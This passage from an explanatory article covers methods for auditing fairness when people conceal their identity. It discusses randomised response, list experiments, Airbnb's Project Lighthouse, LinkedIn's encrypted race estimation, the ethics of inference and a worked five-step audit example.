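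Let *P* be the chance of getting the second statement, *φ* the share who answer yes, and *π* the share who have hidden their group. If everyone follows the instructions, then

*φ* = *Pπ* + (1 − *P*)(1 − *π*), so *π* = [*φ* − (1 − *P*)] / (2*P* − 1).

With two coins, *P* is 0.75. If 55% of people answer yes, the estimated share who have hidden their group is (0.55 − 0.25)/0.5, or 60%.

A single answer still changes the odds that a person hid their group, but it doesn't prove whether they did. In this survey, the chance is 82% for someone who says yes and 33% for someone who says no.

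This protection makes the estimate less precise. *Some Questions on Randomized Response Technique* (2017) gives the variance as *φ*(1 − *φ*)/[*n*(2*P* − 1)²] for *n* respondents. With 1,000 people, the 95% margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. The auditor would need about four times as many people to match that precision. QuantEcon's *Randomized Response Surveys* shows that the error falls as *P* rises, but a higher *P* also makes each answer more revealing.

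The extra effort is worthwhile if many people would lie when asked directly. If 60% of people had hidden their group and 30% of those denied it, a direct survey would put the share at 42%, however many people took part.

Randomised response can do worse than a direct question if people ignore the coins. Suppose a fifth of those who have hidden their group say no whatever they toss. The share answering yes falls to 46% and the estimate to 42%. If the same fifth had lied when asked directly, the estimate would have been 48%.

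Earlier research by John and colleagues suggested that participants in randomised response surveys may not follow the random device as instructed. Partly for this reason, Aksoy, Carpenter and Sansone (2022) chose another method in *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against Transgender People*. They also cite Coutts and Jann, who found that people trusted randomised response less than list experiments.

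### List experiments

In a list experiment, people say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The researcher randomly gives half of them a short list and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the short list averages 1.9 true statements and the long list 2.5, the sensitive statement is true of about 60% of people.

Aksoy and colleagues used a double list experiment to measure attitudes towards transgender people at work. They recruited 1,806 Americans online in January 2022, matched to the US population by race, sex and age. The researchers wrote two lists of four ordinary statements, A and B, and added the sensitive statement to list A for half the participants and to list B for the other half. Everyone therefore gave information about the sensitive statement, and the researchers averaged the estimates from the two lists.

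When asked directly, 80.1% of respondents said they would be comfortable with a transgender manager, compared with an estimated 73% in the list experiment. Support for a law against employment discrimination towards transgender people was 79.5% by direct question and 73.7% by list. The direct questions were part of an anonymous online survey, so people might misreport even more on a less private form, such as one an employer keeps.

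These participants were hiding an opinion, so the study supports the method but does not show how many people hide an identity. The list format alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since an added statement about recent rain produced no significant misreporting in an earlier list experiment by Coffman and colleagues.

A list doesn't protect people who answer that all or none of its statements are true of them. Aksoy and colleagues reduced the risk of exposure by including one statement that is true of most people, one that is false for most, and two that are rarely true of the same person. The researcher must also assume that the extra statement doesn't change how people respond to the others, and that people count honestly, but someone alarmed by a question about their identity might lower their count.

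List experiments can also be too imprecise to be useful, especially for rare traits, as Aksoy and colleagues note, citing Karlan and Zinman. If people's counts typically vary by about one statement, a single list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so an auditor couldn't use it to detect concealment by 5% of users.

An auditor also needs to ask whom people are hiding from. Some LGBTQ+ users tell a chatbot things they keep from their neighbours, while others trust their neighbours more than the company that runs it. The auditor could ask separate random samples about hiding from the company, from other users and from the software, but each sample would have to be large.

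### Perceived race at Airbnb

Surveys produce estimates for groups, but an auditor comparing outcomes usually needs labels attached to individual records. One way to limit the risk of exposing people is to have an outside organisation assign the labels, as Airbnb has done in the United States since 2020 through Project Lighthouse.

The project measures perceived race, meaning the race another person would probably assume from a guest's first name and profile photo. Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, describe how it works:

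1. Airbnb groups or removes details in guests' booking histories until each history matches several others.
2. It sends names and photos to a research partner, using encryption that prevents Airbnb from later linking them back to the anonymised histories.
3. The partner records the race it perceives for each guest.
4. Airbnb alters some of these labels so that guests with matching histories never all have the same one. Otherwise, anyone who knew that a guest was in a group would know the guest's label.

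Basu and colleagues estimated that anonymisation would make the smallest change they could reliably detect up to 20% larger. A researcher could offset that with up to 44% more data.

Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports that 91.4% of attempted bookings by guests perceived as Black succeeded in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. Airbnb based the 2021 figures on a random sample of 750,000 reservation requests. By 2023 the rates had risen to 94.8% and 96.2%, narrowing the gap from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The relative difference in failure rates shrank much less. Attempts by guests perceived as Black failed 1.46 times as often as those by guests perceived as white in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023.

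Airbnb credits several changes, including wider access to a feature that lets guests book without a host's approval, but the figures don't separate their effects. Since 2018, Airbnb has also concealed guests' photos on their behalf until the host accepts the booking, which slightly narrowed the gap.

Perceived race suits this audit because hosts respond to the race they perceive. A Black guest whom hosts take for white therefore belongs with white guests in this audit. Perceived race would be the wrong label for measuring how Black guests fare overall, because it would leave out those who pass as white. The booking figures also leave out anyone who stopped trying to book after earlier rejections.

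Guests perceived as "other/unknown" had a success rate of 93.2% in 2021 and 95.8% in 2023. This category combines guests of other perceived races with those whose race the partner couldn't judge, but publishing its rate is more informative than leaving out unlabelled people, as New York's hiring audits do.

According to Airbnb's help page, the project includes only some US hosts and guests, who can opt out in their account's privacy settings. An auditor should learn how many opted out and how often their bookings succeeded, since people who distrust the project may have had worse experiences.

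### Encrypted matching at LinkedIn

LinkedIn keeps race estimates and test results with separate internal teams. Only about 6% of its US members have stated their race in its voluntary survey. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) reports that different types of members respond for different reasons, so results for that 6% may not apply to everyone else. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the corrected estimates had the right direction, but their size was hard to get right.

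LinkedIn therefore combines the survey answers with race probabilities based on surnames and postcodes. One team holds the probabilities, and another holds the results of the product it wants to test. They combine them as follows:

1. The first team encrypts its member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
2. The product team adds its own layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and returns them. It also sends its own encrypted IDs and test results.
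3. The first team adds its layer to the product team's IDs. The order of the layers makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
4. The first team unlocks the probabilities and uses them as weights to add up the test results, which stay encrypted.
5. The product team decrypts only the totals and calculates an average for each group.

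Neither team ever holds a readable record containing a member's ID, race probabilities and test result together.

LinkedIn also applies randomised response to the survey answers, replacing about 5% of them with another category. This protects people much less than the coin survey does, because a two-coin answer can change the odds about a person by a factor of up to 3, while one of LinkedIn's randomised answers can change them by a factor of up to 90. Osoba and colleagues acknowledge that this is weak by itself and rely on the encryption and deletion for most of the protection. Members must also trust LinkedIn with their true answers before it randomises them, whereas people in Warner's survey never reveal theirs.

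Osoba and colleagues tested two ranking systems for racial bias. The first ranks members, and they found no significant evidence that its top six positions unfairly favoured either Black, Hispanic and Native American members or everyone else. The second recommends items to members, and they found no significant difference in the quality of its recommendations across six racial groups.

These results are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they may appear. Many members' names and addresses reveal little about their race, and such members count almost equally towards every group, which makes any gap look smaller. LinkedIn also looks for groups whose confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a difference about 40% larger than a standard significance test does. The intervals also don't account for errors in the race probabilities.

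Every group in LinkedIn's recommendation test scored below 80% of the average for all the system's users, so the people LinkedIn could test evidently differed from its users as a whole. Osoba and colleagues think the scores were low because the test excluded people outside the United States and residents of some states with stricter privacy laws.

| | Airbnb | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the label | Outside partner's judgement of a name and photo | Surname, postcode and a voluntary survey |
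| What the label represents | Race others are likely to perceive | Probability of belonging to each of six groups |
| Main protection | Separate partner and anonymised histories | Encryption between two internal teams |
| Who can opt out | US hosts and guests in the project | US members |
| Published result | Black–white booking gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points | No significant gaps in two ranking systems |

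Smaller organisations may struggle to copy LinkedIn's method. Osoba and colleagues found that testing and debugging the exchange between teams cost at least ten times as much as for a comparable system run by one team.

### Labels that users give to someone else

People may be more willing to share their identity with a researcher or community group than with the company that runs the chatbot. An auditor could use donated chat histories, as Zaman and Garimella did, to study errors without the company learning who took part.

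For *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI workers through groups such as Black in AI and Queer in AI instead of through employers. They collected no email or IP addresses, let people skip any question, and used a separate form for a prize draw. When comparing across employers, they did not report results for groups of fewer than 30.

But that last safeguard removes the smallest groups from the results. Volunteers also differ from other users. People who fear exposure may not donate a chat history to anyone, and the survey of AI workers probably attracted those most interested in discrimination. An auditor should treat such samples as evidence about the people who took part, and use another source to estimate how many others there are.

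### The case for leaving hidden identities alone

When a company infers an identity that someone withheld, it can create the record that person was trying to avoid. Osoba and colleagues warn that someone might identify individuals from supposedly anonymous results or reuse the data to discriminate. They argue that such harms fall hardest on the people the audit is supposed to protect, and grow with the amount of data and how long the company keeps it. Basu and colleagues point out that a wrong guess can also hurt people. The transgender man who feared that chatbots were connected to the government would not be much reassured to hear that a company had inferred his gender to help him.

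Requiring people to state their identity could also make the data worse. In the Georgian trust game, only one Armenian trustee stayed silent, while 43% claimed a Georgian name. If an assistant required an answer before anyone could use it, some people who now leave the question blank would probably lie. This would replace blanks that auditors can count with false answers they usually can't detect.

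Publishing the amount of concealment might also weaken the protection it gives. The Georgian pupils believed every message about a partner's name. If they had learned that 43% of the Armenians were lying, they might have stopped believing anyone, including the real Georgians. An auditor should therefore avoid publishing details that would help others recognise people who are passing.

### The case for measuring anyway

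If nobody measures a system's results by group, a company can leave a harm in place without knowing its size. Guests had already described racial discrimination on Airbnb under the hashtag #AirbnbWhileBlack, but their stories could not show how much more often Black guests' bookings failed, or whether the gap was shrinking.

Inferring an identity is easier to justify when the decision-maker can already see the signals. Airbnb's partner makes roughly the same guess that a host could make from a guest's name and photo. Inference is much harder to justify for religion, sexuality or transgender status when a user has deliberately given no sign of it, because it could expose something that nobody else in the exchange knew. For those groups, an auditor should rely on anonymous surveys and volunteers, and accept a wide range of possible gaps if too few people take part.

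Consent is harder to settle. Airbnb and LinkedIn both include people unless they opt out, which covers far more users than a voluntary survey. But someone who has never heard of the setting hasn't consented. Asking permission first respects their choice, but coverage can be as low as LinkedIn's 6%. A reasonable compromise is to tell every user about the setting directly, with the opt-out in the same message, and to require explicit permission for the most sensitive characteristics.

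LinkedIn's other safeguards include deleting individual records after each test, requiring legal approval, and setting a minimum group size. Companies also need to guard against differencing, which is comparing two totals to learn about one person. If one report covers 50 people and the next covers 49 of them, subtracting one total from the other reveals the missing person's result. In the European Union, the ban on sharing sensitive data collected for bias checks could rule out an outside partner like Airbnb's, so a company there might need to keep the work in-house, as LinkedIn does.

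### An audit in five steps

An auditor could combine these methods on the invented voice assistant. In the version where 60% of group B adapt their speech and leave the group question blank, the log has 10,000 people labelled A, with 500 errors, 4,000 labelled B, with 800 errors, and 6,000 with no label. An auditor who dropped the unlabelled people would report a gap of 15 percentage points, although the error rates of the two full groups differ by only 7.8 points.

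1. **Count the unknowns by outcome.** The unlabelled users had 480 errors, a rate of 8%. That is well below the 20% rate for labelled members of B, so dropping these users could exaggerate the gap. If the auditor knows nothing else about them, the gap could be anywhere from −0.9 to 25.3 points.
2. **Survey concealment.** The auditor invites all 480 unlabelled users whose request failed, and 480 whose request succeeded, to a two-coin survey about whether they belong to B. All of them do, so about 75% of each set answer yes. The estimated share is 100%, with a margin of error of about 8 points. The auditor can ask directly whether people change their speech for the assistant, since many users discuss this openly.
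3. **Test natural inputs.** The auditor pays members of B, including some who don't use the assistant, to record the same requests in natural and adapted speech. The error rates are 20% and 8%. With A's rate at 5%, the natural-behaviour gap is 15 points.
4. **Bound the gap.** The survey indicates that at least 92% of the unlabelled users in each set belong to B. The experienced gap must then be between 7.1 and 8.6 points.
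5. **Report the cost of adapting.** If adapting once is again a twentieth as bad as an error, the total burden gap is 10.8 points, 3 more than the experienced gap.

The second step narrows the range most and is also the easiest to get wrong. Suppose a fifth of the unlabelled members of B say no whatever the coins show. The survey would then estimate that 70% of the unlabelled users belong to B, and the estimated gap would be 8.4 points, still close to the truth. But if only people whose requests had failed did this, the estimated gap would fall to 5.2 points. The auditor should therefore report results for a range of evasion rates, particularly if people with bad experiences seem more suspicious of the survey.

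People who ignore the invitation could cause a similar error. People who have stopped using the assistant won't get one if the auditor invites only current users, so the auditor needs to look for them elsewhere, perhaps through the community groups that supply the recordings.

### What the audit should disclose

Readers also need enough detail to judge the results. Tomar proposes nine disclosures for audits that compare ways of making a model fairer and then recommend one.

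| Disclosure | What the audit should state |
|---|---|
| Candidates | Every fix it could have recommended |
| Selection rule | How it chose among them, including how it broke ties |
| Equivalent candidates | Which fixes produced identical predictions |
| Rerun baseline | How often the recommendation changes between runs with complete labels |
| Label availability | How many people had labels and how many did not |
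| Reason for missing labels | Whether the loss was random, and which groups it affected |
| Combined groups | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex |
| Worst-served group | Its accuracy, alongside accuracy for everyone |
| Identity of that group | Which group it is, and how often that changes between runs |

In Tomar's simulated audits, hiding labels changed the recommended fix 37.3% of the time, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it 53.8% of the time. Without the rerun baseline, an auditor could blame missing labels for changes that are common even when labels are complete. The rerun also used a different sample of records, so the 53.8% includes the effect of changing the sample as well as randomness in the software.

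With no labels, the recommendation changed in 60.2% of comparisons, more often than in a rerun. But in that case three of the five possible fixes made identical predictions, and the audit chose among them alphabetically. When Tomar counted the identical fixes as one, the figure fell to 43.7%.

Tomar kept the true labels for measuring each group's results, so none of these figures shows that an audit can safely measure gaps when labels are missing.

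Tomar considers the disclosures easy to make because none requires demographic data that the institution doesn't already have. That argument is less convincing for the disclosure of why labels are missing. A researcher running a simulation decides whose labels to hide, but an auditor working from a real log would usually need something like the two-coin survey to find out which groups withheld them.
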